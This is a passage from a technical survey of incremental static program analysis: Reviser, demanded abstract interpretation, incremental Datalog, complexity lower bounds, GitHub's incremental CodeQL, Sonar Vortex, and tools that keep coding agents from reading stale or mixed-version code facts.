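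They tested the algorithm on real bug fixes in eight Java projects. In one project, people had changed 13 lines, but Reviser's comparison reported 219. Across all eight, Reviser's comparison reported 436 changed lines and the new algorithm reported 32. The average reduction per project was 82 percent. They used their own version of Reviser's method because they couldn't build the original. They didn't measure how much time the smaller set of changes would save in a complete analysis. They also left out edits that add or remove certain small functions defined inside other code, because the compiler numbers those functions by position as well.

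A match shows only where an old fact belongs in the new version. The fact may no longer hold there. For example, the line `x = x + y + z` can produce a different number if an edit above it changed `x`. Jana and colleagues prove that every match is correct, but the proof assumes that an unchanged line always turns into the same steps. That assumption can fail if an edit elsewhere changes `x` from a number to text, because Java then joins the values instead of adding them.

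### Demanded abstract interpretation

IFDS works with a finite set of facts, but there are infinitely many possible ranges like "0 to 4096". Abstract interpretation can handle ranges. It runs the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Stein and colleagues developed a version that is incremental and demand-driven and can work with any such description.

One system keeps a graph of cells. Some cells hold program statements, and others hold results, which are what the analysis knows at a point in the program. Each result cell records the calculation that produces it and the cells that calculation uses. When someone asks for a result, the system fills in only the cells that result needs. After an edit, it immediately empties every result cell that depends on the changed statement, but it doesn't recompute them until someone asks for them.

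In one example, a function joins two lists and uses a loop to find the end of the first. Someone adds a logging statement on a path that skips the loop. To work out the state at the end of the function, the system analyses two statements, merges two paths and reuses its earlier result for the loop.

Loops need special treatment because the graph can't contain cycles. The system starts with two cells for the beginning of the loop, one for the first time the analysis reaches it and one for the next. If the two results differ, it adds another copy of the loop's result cells and goes round again. Consider this program, in which `y` counts matches:

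```
y := 0
while moreInput():
    if isMatch() then y := y + 1
```

When the loop starts, `y` is 0. After one pass it is 0 or 1. The analysis could continue with 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and so on forever, so abstract interpretation uses a shortcut called widening, which replaces the growing upper limit with infinity. The second cell therefore contains "0 or more". This differs from the first cell, so the system adds a third, which also contains "0 or more". The last two cells match, so the analysis has reached a fixpoint.

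Now someone changes the first line to `y := 5`. The system discards the extra copies, goes back to two empty cells, and computes 5, "5 or more" and "5 or more" again. The old range of "0 or more" can't affect the new result because the system doesn't start from it. Stein and colleagues prove that the results always match a full re-analysis, and that the process finishes if the underlying analysis does.

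The system can also keep a separate table of calculation results, indexed by their inputs. If a cell recomputed after an edit has its old value, the next calculation has the same inputs as before, and the system can look up its result. This has much the same effect as early cutoff, although the system still has to refill each empty cell. It can delete table entries to save memory, but must recompute them if it needs them later.

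Waiting to recompute results until someone asks for them is useful when edits come in bursts. If an agent edits a function 20 times before asking about it, the system empties the affected cells up to 20 times but computes the answer once. Waiting helps little when the system checks the whole program after every commit, because each check needs all the results.

### Deleting facts in Datalog

Some analysers are sets of rules written in Datalog, a logic language. Each rule derives new facts from existing ones, and a solver applies the rules until it reaches a fixpoint. Let `a` be the main function of a program, and let an edge from one function to another mean that the first calls the second. Two rules define which functions the program can reach:

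```
reachable(y) if edge(a, y)
reachable(y) if reachable(x) and edge(x, y)
```

Suppose that a call graph has the edges a→b, b→c and c→b, so both b and c are reachable from a. If someone deletes a→b, b and c still call each other, but the program can no longer reach either.

*Maintaining Views Incrementally*, a 1993 paper about databases, describes two ways to update such facts. The counting method stores the number of ways to derive each fact and removes the fact when its count falls to zero. For rules without recursion, this identifies exactly the facts that change. The second rule above is recursive, though, because it uses `reachable` to derive `reachable`. Simple counting then gives the wrong answer:

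| | Ways to derive "b is reachable" | Ways to derive "c is reachable" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2 (from a, from c) | 1 (from b) |
| After the edit, by counting | 1 (from c) | 1 (from b) |
| Correct result | 0 | 0 |

Neither count reaches zero, so b and c each remain reachable because of the other. A tool that looks for dead code would miss both functions.

The 1993 paper's other method, delete-and-rederive, first deletes every fact that has a derivation using the deleted edge, even if the fact has other derivations. Here it removes "b is reachable", then "c is reachable", which depended on it. It then restores any deleted fact that it can still derive from what remains. In this case it restores nothing, because each of these facts can now be derived only from the other.

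*Fixed-Point Scaffolding in the Clef Programming Language* (2026) states the general principle that once the premise behind two stored facts is gone, their support for each other isn't enough to justify reusing them. Reviser and demanded abstract interpretation avoid the problem by discarding the old results of an affected loop. Delete-and-rederive deletes the affected facts first, then tries to restore those that are still valid.

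That can waste a lot of work. Suppose the program also had an edge a→c. After someone deletes a→b, both functions are still reachable, b through c, but delete-and-rederive would remove both facts and then put them back. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017) reduces this waste by counting recursive and non-recursive derivations separately. Because c has a non-recursive derivation, directly from a, the paper's algorithm can keep it and restore only b.

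### From facts to ranges

Unlike reachability, which is either true or false, a range can grow or shrink. Ranges form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a smallest member that covers both. For example, the smallest range that covers both 0 to 3 and 5 to 8 is 0 to 8. *Incrementalizing Lattice-Based Program Analyses in Datalog* (Szabó, Bergmann and colleagues, 2018) extended a system called IncA to handle lattices.

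They show that a range can also depend on itself. In the loop that counts matches, suppose `y` starts at either −1 or 0, so its range inside the loop is "−1 or more". An edit then makes `y` always start at 0. At the beginning of the loop, the analyser combines this new starting value with the old range from the end of the loop, and gets "−1 or more" again, even though `y` can no longer be −1. This range still covers every possible value, so it wouldn't hide a fault, but it is less precise than the range from a full re-analysis and could cause a false alarm.

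Delete-and-rederive can't fix this by itself, because it makes all its deletions before any insertions, and updating a range involves both deleting the old value and inserting a new one. If the analyser mixed deletions with insertions, deleting everything derived from the old range could also delete the new one.

The 2018 version of IncA therefore replaces a range in a single step if the new range contains the old one, and passes the replacement on. Otherwise, it deletes the old range and everything derived from it, then restores whatever still has support. It also stores all the values that contributed to each combined range, so that it can combine the remaining ones after a deletion.

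As a result, two edits of the same size can require different amounts of work. Raising the cap in `readLength` from 4096 to 6000 makes the range grow, so IncA can replace the old range with the new one. If the cap is lowered to 2000, IncA has to delete the old range and derive it again. IncA also stops early when a stored result already covers the change. If `y` starts at −1 and an edit lets it start at 0 as well, only the range before the loop changes, because the loop's range already includes 0.

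Deletions became a problem when Szabó and colleagues applied IncA to whole programs for their 2021 paper. Updating the analysis after deleting one assignment took up to 22 seconds, compared with about 35 seconds for the first full analysis. They replaced IncA's solver with Laddder, which records the round in which it derived each fact. Within a cycle, a fact can depend only on facts from earlier rounds.

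In the first reachability example, the solver derives b from a in round 1, c from b in round 2, and b again from c in round 3. Deleting a→b removes the round 1 derivation, and with it the round 2 and round 3 derivations, which depended on it. If the program also has the edge a→c, c is still reachable in round 1. The solver can then derive b from c, one round later than before, so it doesn't need to delete everything and start again.

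Laddder also accepts more kinds of analysis than the older solver, which required every rule to keep its conclusions as the information grew. Laddder requires only that the rules' combined result doesn't shrink. Suppose an analyser tracks which objects a variable might refer to. While there is only one possibility, one rule identifies the exact function that a call will run. Once there are several, that rule no longer applies, and a different rule lists every function the call might run. The set of possible functions still grows, so Laddder can handle this analysis, but the older solver would never have finished it.

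### What each mechanism stores, and the edits that suit it

| Mechanism | What it stores | Cheap edits | Expensive edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored queries | Answers, and what each query read | Comments, and rewrites that leave an early answer unchanged | Changes to a definition that many queries use |
| Function summaries | A summary of each function | Changes that leave the function's summary the same | Changes in behaviour that affect many callers, direct or indirect |
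| Reviser | Paths from the start of each function to its statements | Changes near the end of a function, outside loops | Changes inside a large loop, or near the start of a long function |
| Demanded abstract interpretation | Results at each point analysed, including each round of a loop | Bursts of edits between questions; changes after a loop | Changes before or inside a loop whose result someone needs |
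| Incremental Datalog | Facts, with counts or round numbers | Additions that lead to few new facts | With delete-and-rederive, deletions that affect many other facts |

The same kind of edit can require different amounts of reanalysis in different tools. Adding a statement at the top of a function makes Reviser redo a lot of work if the statement affects everything below it, but a tool based on summaries analyses the function once and may not need to reanalyse any others.

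### How the tools behave on real commits

Most research on these algorithms doesn't test them on real edits. Wang and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on incremental analysis for Java. All 25 measured speed, but only six took their edits from real commits, and only five checked by experiment that the results matched full re-analysis. For their own study, they found only two tools, Reviser and JavaDL, that ran on real commits without major extra work. JavaDL looks for bug patterns using a language based on Datalog.

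The commits in their study came from 20 open-source projects. Both tools beat full re-analysis on more than 95 percent of the changes, but they used more memory on every change. On average, Reviser used 1.41 times as much and JavaDL 1.55 times. They sometimes used more than twice as much, mostly after large changes to the code or its dependencies. The extra memory stores intermediate results and the records needed to trace an edit's effects.

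In their original tests, Arzt and Bodden found no difference between Reviser's results and those of full re-analysis. Wang and colleagues found differences after 2.76 percent of changes for Reviser and 1.35 percent for JavaDL. The differences were small, at most 3.27 percent of the full results for Reviser. They arose mainly when a project's dependencies changed in complicated ways. For example, a new version of a library function may return a different type of object, while the line that calls it stays the same. If the tool doesn't track the library change properly, it keeps the old result.

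Errors may be a bigger problem in continuous use than in the study. Before each update, Wang and colleagues gave the tool a full analysis of the previous commit, so errors couldn't carry over from one update to the next. A tool that runs continuously starts from its own previous results. If each update independently had a 2.76 percent chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error in 100 updates would be about 94 percent. An occasional full re-analysis would remove accumulated errors.

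The commits probably aren't typical of coding agents either. The tools worked only on projects compatible with Java 7, so the researchers had to use older code. Half the changes in a typical project affected 25 lines or fewer, but the largest affected tens of thousands.

For changes like those, it can be better to run the full analysis again. JavaDL does so after merge commits and major moves or renames. Another system that Wang and colleagues describe switches to full analysis when an update exceeds a time limit, but by then it has already spent that time on the update. They suggest that tools could learn to predict which changes will be too difficult to handle incrementally.

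## When does a small edit force a large re-analysis?

Even with an incremental analyser, a one-line change can take nearly as long to process as the whole program. Sometimes the edit changes a large share of the results, which the analyser then has to recompute. At other times it changes almost none of them, but the analyser has to search much of the program to confirm that.

### Measuring an update by what it changes

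*On the computational complexity of dynamic graph problems* (Ramalingam and Reps, 1996) evaluates incremental algorithms by comparing the time each update takes with the size of the change, counting changes to both the input and the output. The usual measure, how worst-case running time grows with the size of the input, works badly for incremental algorithms. Several of them are no faster in the worst case than starting again, so the measure can't distinguish the good ones from the bad.

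In the message-reading program, rewriting the cap in `readLength` as `min(n, 4096)` changes one function and no summaries, so the size of the change is 1. Raising the cap to 6000 changes one function and three summaries, so the size is 4. If another 500 functions depended on `loadPair` and their summaries all changed too, any analyser would need at least 500 steps just to record the new summaries.

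An incremental algorithm is bounded if the size of the change limits its running time, however large the program is. Ramalingam and Reps found that some problems have algorithms with a polynomial bound, others have only exponential bounds, and some have no bounded algorithm. *Incremental Graph Computations* (Fan, Hu and Tian, 2017) uses a stricter definition that allows only polynomial bounds. Under that definition, graph traversal, connectivity, keyword search and pattern matching are unbounded.

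For example, suppose 1,000 functions call each other in a ring, so that `f1` calls `f2`, `f2` calls `f3`, and so on until `f1000` calls `f1`. The main function calls `f1` and `f500`, and someone deletes the call to `f1`. Every function is still reachable through `f500`, so the output stays the same and the size of the change is 1. A bounded algorithm would have to finish within a fixed number of steps, even for a ring of a million functions.

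At `f1`, however, the analyser finds only one remaining caller, `f1000`. That call keeps `f1` alive only if the program can reach `f1000` without going through `f1`. To check this, the analyser has to trace the calls back about 500 steps to `f500`. If the main function had never called `f500`, the calls around `f1` would look the same, but all 1,000 functions would now be dead code.

An analysis can store more information to avoid some of this work, but it then has to keep that information up to date. Laddder, for example, records the number of the round in which it derived each fact. These numbers show that `f1000` doesn't depend on `f1`, but after the deletion Laddder has to renumber `f1` to `f499`.

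Ramalingam and Reps proved their negative results for "locally persistent" algorithms, which store information at each point in the graph and work outwards from the edit. A different kind of algorithm might avoid the problem. Fan, Hu and Tian suggest the weaker goal of making the amount of computation depend only on the neighbourhood of the change. An analyser could achieve this by ignoring effects more than a few calls away from the edit, but would then miss some faults.

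### Switching features on and off

Researchers use conditional lower bounds to study how slow an update has to be, which boundedness doesn't indicate. These bounds show that a fast algorithm for one problem would also give a surprisingly fast algorithm for another.

Suppose a program has *n* features and *n* library functions. The table shows some of them, with a 1 where a feature calls a function.

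| | `import` | `search` | `export` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `format` | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The main function calls whichever features are switched on. If only `import` is on, the program can reach `parse` but not `format`. To work this out for every library function, the analyser multiplies the table, a matrix *M*, by a list *v* of the features that are on:

(Mv)[i] = 1 if some feature j has M[i,j] = 1 and v[j] = 1

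In the online matrix-vector problem, or OMv, an algorithm can prepare the matrix in advance. It then receives *n* lists of numbers one at a time and must multiply the matrix by each before it sees the next. The obvious method takes about n² steps per list, or n³ in total. Henzinger, Krinninger and colleagues (2015) conjectured in *Unifying and Strengthening Hardness for Dynamic Problems* that no algorithm can solve the problem in n³⁻ᵋ steps for any fixed ε above zero. Larsen and Williams (2016) published a method in *Faster Online Matrix-Vector Multiplication* that takes fewer than n³ steps, but not few enough to disprove the conjecture.

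Moving from one list to the next takes at most *n* edits to the main function, each adding or deleting a call. The analyser must then report which of the *n* library functions are reachable. If it could always process the edits and report the result in much less than n² steps, it would solve OMv faster than the conjecture allows. Searching the whole graph again also takes about n² steps, because the graph can have n² calls. So if the conjecture is true, no incremental method can do much better than a full search for the worst programs and edits of this kind.

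The result depends on the graph being directed. For undirected graphs, known algorithms can handle updates and answer queries in time that grows only as a power of log n.

### What the results of 2026 changed

Before OMv was used as a basis for such bounds, *Popular conjectures imply strong lower bounds for dynamic problems* (Abboud and Vassilevska Williams, 2014) derived them from five other conjectures, three of which have since turned out to be false.

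| Conjecture | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding three of *n* numbers that add up to zero (3SUM) takes about n² steps | False |
| Finding the shortest paths between all pairs of *n* points takes about n³ steps | False |
| Testing whether a logical formula can be true takes almost as long as trying every combination (the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis) | False |
| Finding a triangle in a graph takes clearly more than linear time | Open |
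| Multiplying Boolean matrices without algebraic shortcuts takes about n³ steps | Open |
| OMv takes about n³ steps | Open |

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the first two with an algorithm discovered by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and the shortest-paths problem in n^2.9995. These savings are tiny, but any fixed reduction in the exponent is enough to refute the hypotheses. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis by publishing much faster algorithms for testing formulas.

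The bounds based on the false conjectures have lost their support, but dynamic problems haven't become easier. A proof that a fast dynamic algorithm would give a fast 3SUM algorithm doesn't show the converse. Henzinger and colleagues had already made up for much of the loss by showing that OMv could replace all the earlier conjectures except the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

OMv itself is still open. In November 2026, *Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* used it to prove new lower bounds for reachability in graphs whose edges have times. Hu and Polak, in *Non-Boolean OMv*, caution that OMv has been studied less than some better-known conjectures, and they look for a more believable basis for the same bounds. Since the results of 2026, though, the fact that a conjecture is well known seems to be weaker evidence that it is true.

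Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted three "hinted" versions of the conjecture, in which the algorithm receives a set of possible lists before it learns which one it must use. Their method works only when the set is smaller than about n^0.12. The main lower bounds for updating the inverse of a matrix, a technique behind fast reachability algorithms, use sets of about n^0.53 and still stand.

The new matrix-multiplication exponent of 9/4 doesn't settle OMv either, because in OMv the lists arrive one at a time and an algorithm can't combine them into a second matrix. If all *n* lists were available at once, it could do that and multiply the two matrices in about n^2.25 steps.

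A lower exponent for matrix multiplication does speed up some algorithms for dynamic reachability. The best algorithm that Henzinger and colleagues could cite in 2015 took n^1.449 steps for each edge added or removed, with an immediate answer for one fixed pair of points. Uznański (2026), in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, extended the 9/4 method to matrices of other shapes and reduced this to n^1.30992. For 10,000 functions, this cuts each update from about 625,000 steps to 174,000, ignoring constant factors. But if each function calls only five others, searching the whole call graph takes about 50,000 steps, so starting again is faster.

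Real programs may also be easier than the worst case if the rows of their matrices are less varied. In *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection*, Abboud, Akmal and colleagues (2026) studied matrices with a limited VC-dimension, which measures this variety. In the example, a VC-dimension of 2 means that for some pair of features, there are library functions called by both, by neither, and by each one alone, but no three features show all eight possible patterns. For matrices like this, a known algorithm solves OMv in about n^2.5 steps, and Abboud and colleagues proved that nothing much faster is possible if the conjecture holds. The possible saving shrinks as the VC-dimension rises. They didn't measure call graphs, so how much this would help an analyser is unknown.

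### Edits with wide effects

Plain reachability is quick enough to recompute. Production analysers also track what values variables hold, which objects they refer to, and how data moves between functions. These results take much longer to compute, and one edit can change many of them.

The simplest case is an edit that changes the summary of a widely called function, because the analyser then has to examine every caller. Changes to shared types have a similar effect. Adding a new version of a type that 300 functions use can change what each function might do, even though nobody has edited those functions.

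Edits can also change the call graph. Consider two lines from a web server:

```
handler := chooseHandler(request)
handler.run()
```

The second line calls a different `run` function depending on which object `handler` refers to. Pointer analysis works out which objects those could be. If someone adds a new handler to `chooseHandler`, the second line gains a possible call, and everything the new `run` function does becomes part of the program. That code may create more objects, which lead to more calls. A precise analyser has to compute pointers and calls together for the whole program, because each depends on the other.

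Precise pointer analysis can be slow even without edits. In its most common form, the line `x = y` means that `x` may refer to anything `y` refers to. According to *Conditional Lower Bound for Inclusion-Based Points-to Analysis* (2020), the worst-case time for this form was still cubic despite extensive work, so ten times as many variables could take a thousand times as long. Steensgaard's analysis is less precise because it treats `x` and `y` as referring to the same things, but this makes the problem closer to connectivity in an undirected graph, which is much easier to update.

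Context sensitivity can also multiply the work, because a context-sensitive analyser keeps separate results for each route by which the program can reach a function. With three levels of functions, each called from ten places, there can be 1,000 routes to the bottom one, and an edit to that function may change all 1,000 sets of results. But keeping the results separate can reduce re-analysis when an edit affects only one caller. If that caller starts passing a larger number, the results for the other routes stay the same, whereas an analyser that merged them would have to update everything that used the merged result.

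To keep the routes apart, the analyser has to match each return with the right call, as a parser matches brackets. *On-The-Fly Static Analysis via Dynamic Bidirected Dyck Reachability* (2023) gives a cubic upper bound for this problem and cites a conditional lower bound of n^2.5 for finding all pairs of connected points. That lower bound relies on popular conjectures from before 2026, so it may need a different justification.

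Deletions add to this work because, when someone removes a handler, the analyser has to check whether another part of the program still creates the same kind of object. This is the ring problem again, with many more facts. The records that make such checks fast also take memory.

### Szabó's measurements on CodeQL

Szabó (2023), in *Incrementalizing Production CodeQL Analyses*, studied how often real edits have such wide effects. The study was done at GitHub, which uses CodeQL to look for security faults in pull requests. CodeQL stores facts about the code in a database, then runs each analysis as a query compiled to Datalog. In 2023 it started every scan from scratch. A scan of one Go project with 10,000 lines took about 6 minutes, and *Incremental CodeQL*, a page by the company's research group, GitHub Next, notes that a new scan after correcting a typo in a comment would have taken just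 as long.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Szabó and colleagues made small artificial edits to Java programs and found that most changed few results. Zhao and colleagues deleted and restored up to 1,000 randomly chosen facts about a Java program, and the effects varied so much that they built a solver that starts again when a change looks like it would take too long to process. Random facts can come from all over a program, so their test may have been harsher than a typical commit.

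Szabó therefore used the commit histories of real Ruby projects. The analysis tracked data between functions to find SQL injection, a fault that lets an attacker's input run as a database command. In this first experiment, Szabó ran the ordinary analysis on successive commits and counted how many facts differed, which didn't require an incremental solver. This count is the output part of Ramalingam and Reps's measure.

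Small commits generally changed few results, although wide effects are possible. In the project that GitHub Next plotted, only commits that affected over 1,000 lines changed more than 10 percent of the results, and the other projects showed a similar trend.

Szabó then built a prototype called iQL around an existing incremental Datalog solver. CodeQL could give unchanged parts of the program new identification numbers in each version, which made old facts look new, so Szabó replaced the numbering scheme. In one of the prototype's two versions, a hybrid, the incremental solver handled only the recursive rules, and CodeQL ran the rest from scratch for each commit.

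| | Fully incremental | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis | More than an hour | About 15 minutes |
| Update after a commit of up to 1,000 lines | At most about 15 seconds | Less than a minute |
| Memory | Up to about 70 GB | About 20 GB |

In both versions, update time was proportional to commit size. GitHub Next reports that the fully incremental updates took a few seconds on average, and that automatic checks compared the results with those of a full CodeQL run. At 3 seconds per update, one machine could just keep up with 1,000 commits an hour.

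Memory was the main obstacle. GitHub's standard machines for these scans had 7 GB, and the fully incremental version could use ten times that. Even projects with fewer than 10,000 lines could need tens of gigabytes. If memory grew in proportion to the code, a project with a million lines would need thousands of gigabytes. Some of the memory use came from the borrowed solver, which scaled much worse than CodeQL's own, so a purpose-built one could probably do better. Szabó concluded that memory use needed more work before GitHub could put the method into production.

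### What GitHub made incremental

GitHub's production system took a more limited approach. Its first release, in May 2025, covered JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Ruby and Python. GitHub's *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* reports tests on more than 8,000 repositories, in which scan time fell by 58 percent for the scans that benefited most. GitHub added the remaining languages in September. Its *Incremental security analysis with CodeQL is now available for all languages* (2025) reports that the evaluation step, in which CodeQL runs its queries, became about 5 percent faster for C# and C/C++ and about 20 percent faster for Go.

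Both releases limited the evaluation to new or changed code. But to determine whether a changed line is dangerous, CodeQL may still have to trace where its data comes from and which functions can call the code containing it, and these sources and callers can be anywhere in the program. This probably explains why evaluation time fell so little for some languages.

In March 2026, GitHub (2026) made database preparation incremental too. CodeQL now creates a small database for the code in a pull request and combines it with a stored database for the rest of the project. In June, GitHub extended this to C/C++ and Go. The March figures come from more than 100,000 repositories and the June figures from more than 15,000, all averaged over seven days.

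| Language | Time saved when a full scan takes under 3 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes | Over 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 29% | 47% | 70% |
| Python | 11% | 57% | 70% |
| Ruby | 10% | 43% | 63% |
| Java | 22% | 32% | 51% |
| C/C++ | 17% | 34% | 46% |
| Go | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| C# | 4% | 6% | 8% |

A typical ten-minute scan would fall to about 3 minutes for JavaScript, 5.4 for C/C++ and 9.2 for C#. These savings are useful, but the scans would still take far longer than Szabó's updates, which took a few seconds. The main reason is probably that GitHub describes reusing only the input to the analysis, a database of facts about the code, while Szabó's prototype also kept the conclusions and updated them. Keeping the conclusions is why the prototype needed so much memory.

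Every scan also has steps that reuse doesn't shorten, such as starting a machine and loading the stored database. Suppose reuse affects 60 percent of a scan and makes that part four times as fast. The whole scan then takes 55 percent of its original time, because the other 40 percent hasn't changed. Fixed steps take up a larger share of a short scan, which fits the pattern in the table. GitHub doesn't publish a breakdown or explain the small gains in C#.

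At 1,000 scans an hour, ten-minute C/C++ scans need at least 167 machines. The average saving reduces that to 90. The number of machines still grows in proportion to the number of scans, so doubling the agents' activity would use up the whole gain. The faster method works only with CodeQL's default set of queries, and only on projects that CodeQL can process without building them.

Since the first release, the CodeQL scan of a pull request has returned only new alerts within the changed lines. GitHub says developers see the same alerts as before, because it already hid the others. But this rule can hide warnings about faults that an edit causes elsewhere. In the earlier example, raising the cap in `readLength` caused a fault in `loadPair`, which nobody had edited. If an analyser placed its warning in `loadPair`, the pull request wouldn't show it. The scheduled scans of the entire codebase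 could still report it, but perhaps only after the change had merged.

### Sonar's analysis for agents

Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, claims in its documentation that Sonar Vortex checks an agent's changes in seconds, with the same precision as a scan in continuous integration. The claim comes without published timings or a comparison of results.

During an ordinary scan in continuous integration, Sonar stores the project's dependencies, compiled files, type information and build settings. When an agent edits a file, Vortex restores this context and analyses the file without preparing everything again. Sonar's *Agentic Analysis* describes an earlier test version that worked on one or more files at a time. Its API accepted the path and contents of a single file.

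Results in seconds are plausible for a job of that size. With stored type information, for example, an analyser can check that a file calls a library function correctly without reading the library's source. But examining one file in full context is a smaller task than updating every result that an edit may have changed. If `readLength` and `loadPair` are in different files and the agent submits only the file containing `readLength`, checking that file alone wouldn't find the new fault in `loadPair`. Sonar does offer taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program, in Vortex for five languages, but it doesn't explain how far beyond the edited file that analysis goes.

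*Interactive Abstract Interpretation* (2022) makes a similar distinction about an older layered system, which analysed code locally first and then widened its scope. Developers received some warnings sooner, but the whole-program analysis took as long as before. An agent can correct many mistakes immediately after a fast check of its own file, but the wider analysis still has to run elsewhere.

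## Can a quick answer describe code that no longer exists?

Results that arrive in seconds help an agent only if they describe the code it is working on. Suppose an agent raises the cap in `readLength` from 4096 to 6000 and immediately asks a code-search tool about `load`. The tool stores facts about the program and updates them after each edit. It could return any of these answers:

| Answer | Cap in `readLength` | Bytes `load` can request |
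|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6000 | 0 to 6000 |
| Complete but old | 4096 | 0 to 4096 |
| Mixed | 6000 | 0 to 4096 |
| Wrong because of a bug in the incremental algorithm | 6000 | 0 to 4096, even after the update has finished |

Unlike the old answer, which was true a moment ago, the mixed answer was never true of any version. It looks current because it includes the agent's own edit, so the agent might conclude that `load` has a separate cap. A bug can produce the same combination, and then waiting doesn't help.

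### Old code in the prompt

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested how language models respond to outdated code in their prompts. They found 17 changes to functions' parameters in five Python libraries and asked two models to write code that calls each changed function. When the prompt included the current version of the function, neither model wrote an obsolete call. When it included only the old version, one model wrote an obsolete call 15 times and the other 13 times, usually by leaving out a newly required argument.

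With neither version in the prompt, the models wrote no obsolete calls, but each got only one call right. With both versions, obsolete calls fell to four and five out of 17, and the order of the versions made no overall difference.

These rates are probably much higher than in normal use. Both models were small and are now old, and the prompts deliberately hid which version was current. In earlier trials, strong models could ignore misleading code when the task named the version they should use.

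Agents also send the model out-of-date code, because whatever they read stays in the text they send. In *StateTape*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 48 long tasks and examined this text at 403 points, each just before the agent began editing. The agent didn't need 73.4 percent of the text, and its own later edits had made 72.3 percent of that unneeded part out of date. So more than half of the text described code that had since changed.

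The StateTape system keeps a graph of functions and calls. After each edit, it marks any text the agent holds about a function whose code or calls have changed. A small language model then refreshes the text, removes it, or prompts the agent to rerun a test. StateTape also fetches related code that the agent hasn't read. Across six agents, StateTape raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 2.7 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Some of that gain came from the newly fetched code, so the gain doesn't measure the harm done by old text alone.

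### Shi's rename example and the one-version rule

Shi used Codetrip, an open-source tool Shi wrote, to study mixed answers. Its `brief` query returns a function's source, the functions it calls, and its callers. Codetrip keeps the source and the call graph in separate stores, which can finish updating at different times.

In Shi's example, `codetripLiveCaller` calls `codetripLiveTarget`. An edit renames the second function to `codetripLiveTargetRenamed` and changes the call to match. An earlier version of Codetrip read the source directly from disk, and in one trial it returned the new source with a stored call to the old name. An agent could mistake this for a broken call and try to repair it, or waste time rereading the files.

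Shi's rule requires all the facts in one answer to come from the same version of the code. The tool must also have finished preparing every kind of fact the query needs from that version. Until then, it can wait, refuse to answer, or answer entirely from the old version. The rule doesn't guarantee that the analysis is right, because an analyser can still miss a call in a version it has finished processing.

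To follow the rule, Codetrip keeps its own copy of the source, labelled with a version number, and `brief` reads that copy instead of the live files. After an edit, the tool prepares the new facts while the old version remains visible. It then publishes the update in five steps:

1. Save the complete set of changes in a journal on disk.
2. Update the stored source and the index of function names.
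3. Save information about the state of the index.
4. Update the call graph and its version number in one indivisible step, which makes the new version visible.
5. Clear the journal.

Queries wait while these steps run. If the tool crashes partway through, it uses the journal to finish the update when it restarts, before it answers any queries.

### What Shi's trials found

Shi tested both methods on Gin, a web framework written in Go, using five scripted edits: renaming a function, adding a caller, changing a function's parameters, deleting a function and moving one. Shi ran each edit 30 times with each method. A test program queried the tool immediately after each edit, then repeatedly until the answer was up to date.

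Without the rule, 2 of the 150 trials gave an unsafe answer, compared with none of the 150 with it. One was the mixed answer after the rename. The other was an invalid answer after a deletion, meaning it was malformed, referred to something missing or didn't fit any single version. Once the updates had finished, every result from both methods matched a full rebuild, so testing only the final results would have missed both failures.

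The counts are weak evidence. If the rule made no difference, both failures would still have about a one in four chance of falling in the group without it. The design is a better reason to believe the rule works, because Codetrip can't combine live source with an old call graph if it never uses live source in its answers.

Both failures came from queries made less than a millisecond after the edit, and correct answers were available about three quarters of a second later. With the rule, the median delay before an up-to-date answer was 0.75 to 1.19 seconds, depending on the edit. This delay would rarely slow an agent that takes several seconds to choose its next query. But if one index received 1,000 edits an hour, it would be updating at least a fifth of the time.

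Shi also killed the tool at five points during publication, 30 times per point in both Gin and Cobra, another Go project. The tool recovered the complete new version in all 300 trials, with median recovery times of 77 to 131 milliseconds. Shi excluded and reran one further trial because the disk had filled up.

In a separate probe, Shi tested two other released tools, CodeGraph and codebase-memory-mcp, on the same rename in Gin. Each gave a mixed answer in all 30 trials, while Codetrip gave none in 30. CodeGraph's mixed answers came during its automatic update. In this setup, codebase-memory-mcp needed a manual command to update its index, and Shi queried it before running that command. Its mixed answers would have continued until someone ran the command. Both tools gave correct answers after updating.

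These experiments show that mixed answers can happen, but not how often agents encounter them. Shi scripted the edits, timed the queries to catch short gaps, and used only two fairly small Go projects. Shi wrote both Codetrip and the tests. No coding agent took part, so the experiments didn't measure whether mixed answers lead to worse code. They also don't show how much delay the rule adds, because the measured delays include all the work of detecting and analysing the edit.

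### Testing incremental results against full re-analysis

Shi's rule can't correct an error in the incremental algorithm. The usual way to find such an error is to compare the incremental results with those of a full re-analysis. *incremental_checker.py*, a test script for the Python type checker mypy, does this over a project's history. It runs a full check on every commit and saves the output. Then it runs the incremental check on each commit in turn, starting from the first, and reports any differences from the saved output.

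This test, unlike Wang and colleagues' tests, lets early errors carry over from one commit to the next. The script compares only the printed messages, so a wrong stored fact can go unnoticed until it changes a message.

*Interactive Abstract Interpretation* reports a similar test of Goblint, an analyser for C programs with several threads. The researchers followed 17 sequences of commits to zstd, a compression library, using Goblint's fastest setting. In 14 sequences, the incremental results were less precise than full re-analysis at no more than 5 percent of the points in the program. One sequence lost precision at between 15 and 20 percent of points. The other two lost precision at more than 60 percent of points, one of them after only two updates.

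These losses of precision can cause false alarms, but they don't hide faults. They happen partly because Goblint collects all the values that any thread might write to a shared variable. If an edit changes the value a thread writes from 1 to 2, Goblint may keep both. An option called restarting clears some of these old values.

The researchers showed the difference on a program with real data races, in which threads use the same data without proper coordination. A developer turned off two debugging flags, which made one of the unsafe accesses unreachable. The quick update took 4 seconds and still reported the race, while an update with restarting took 6 seconds and removed the warning. An agent that saw only the quick result might keep trying to fix a fault that was already gone.

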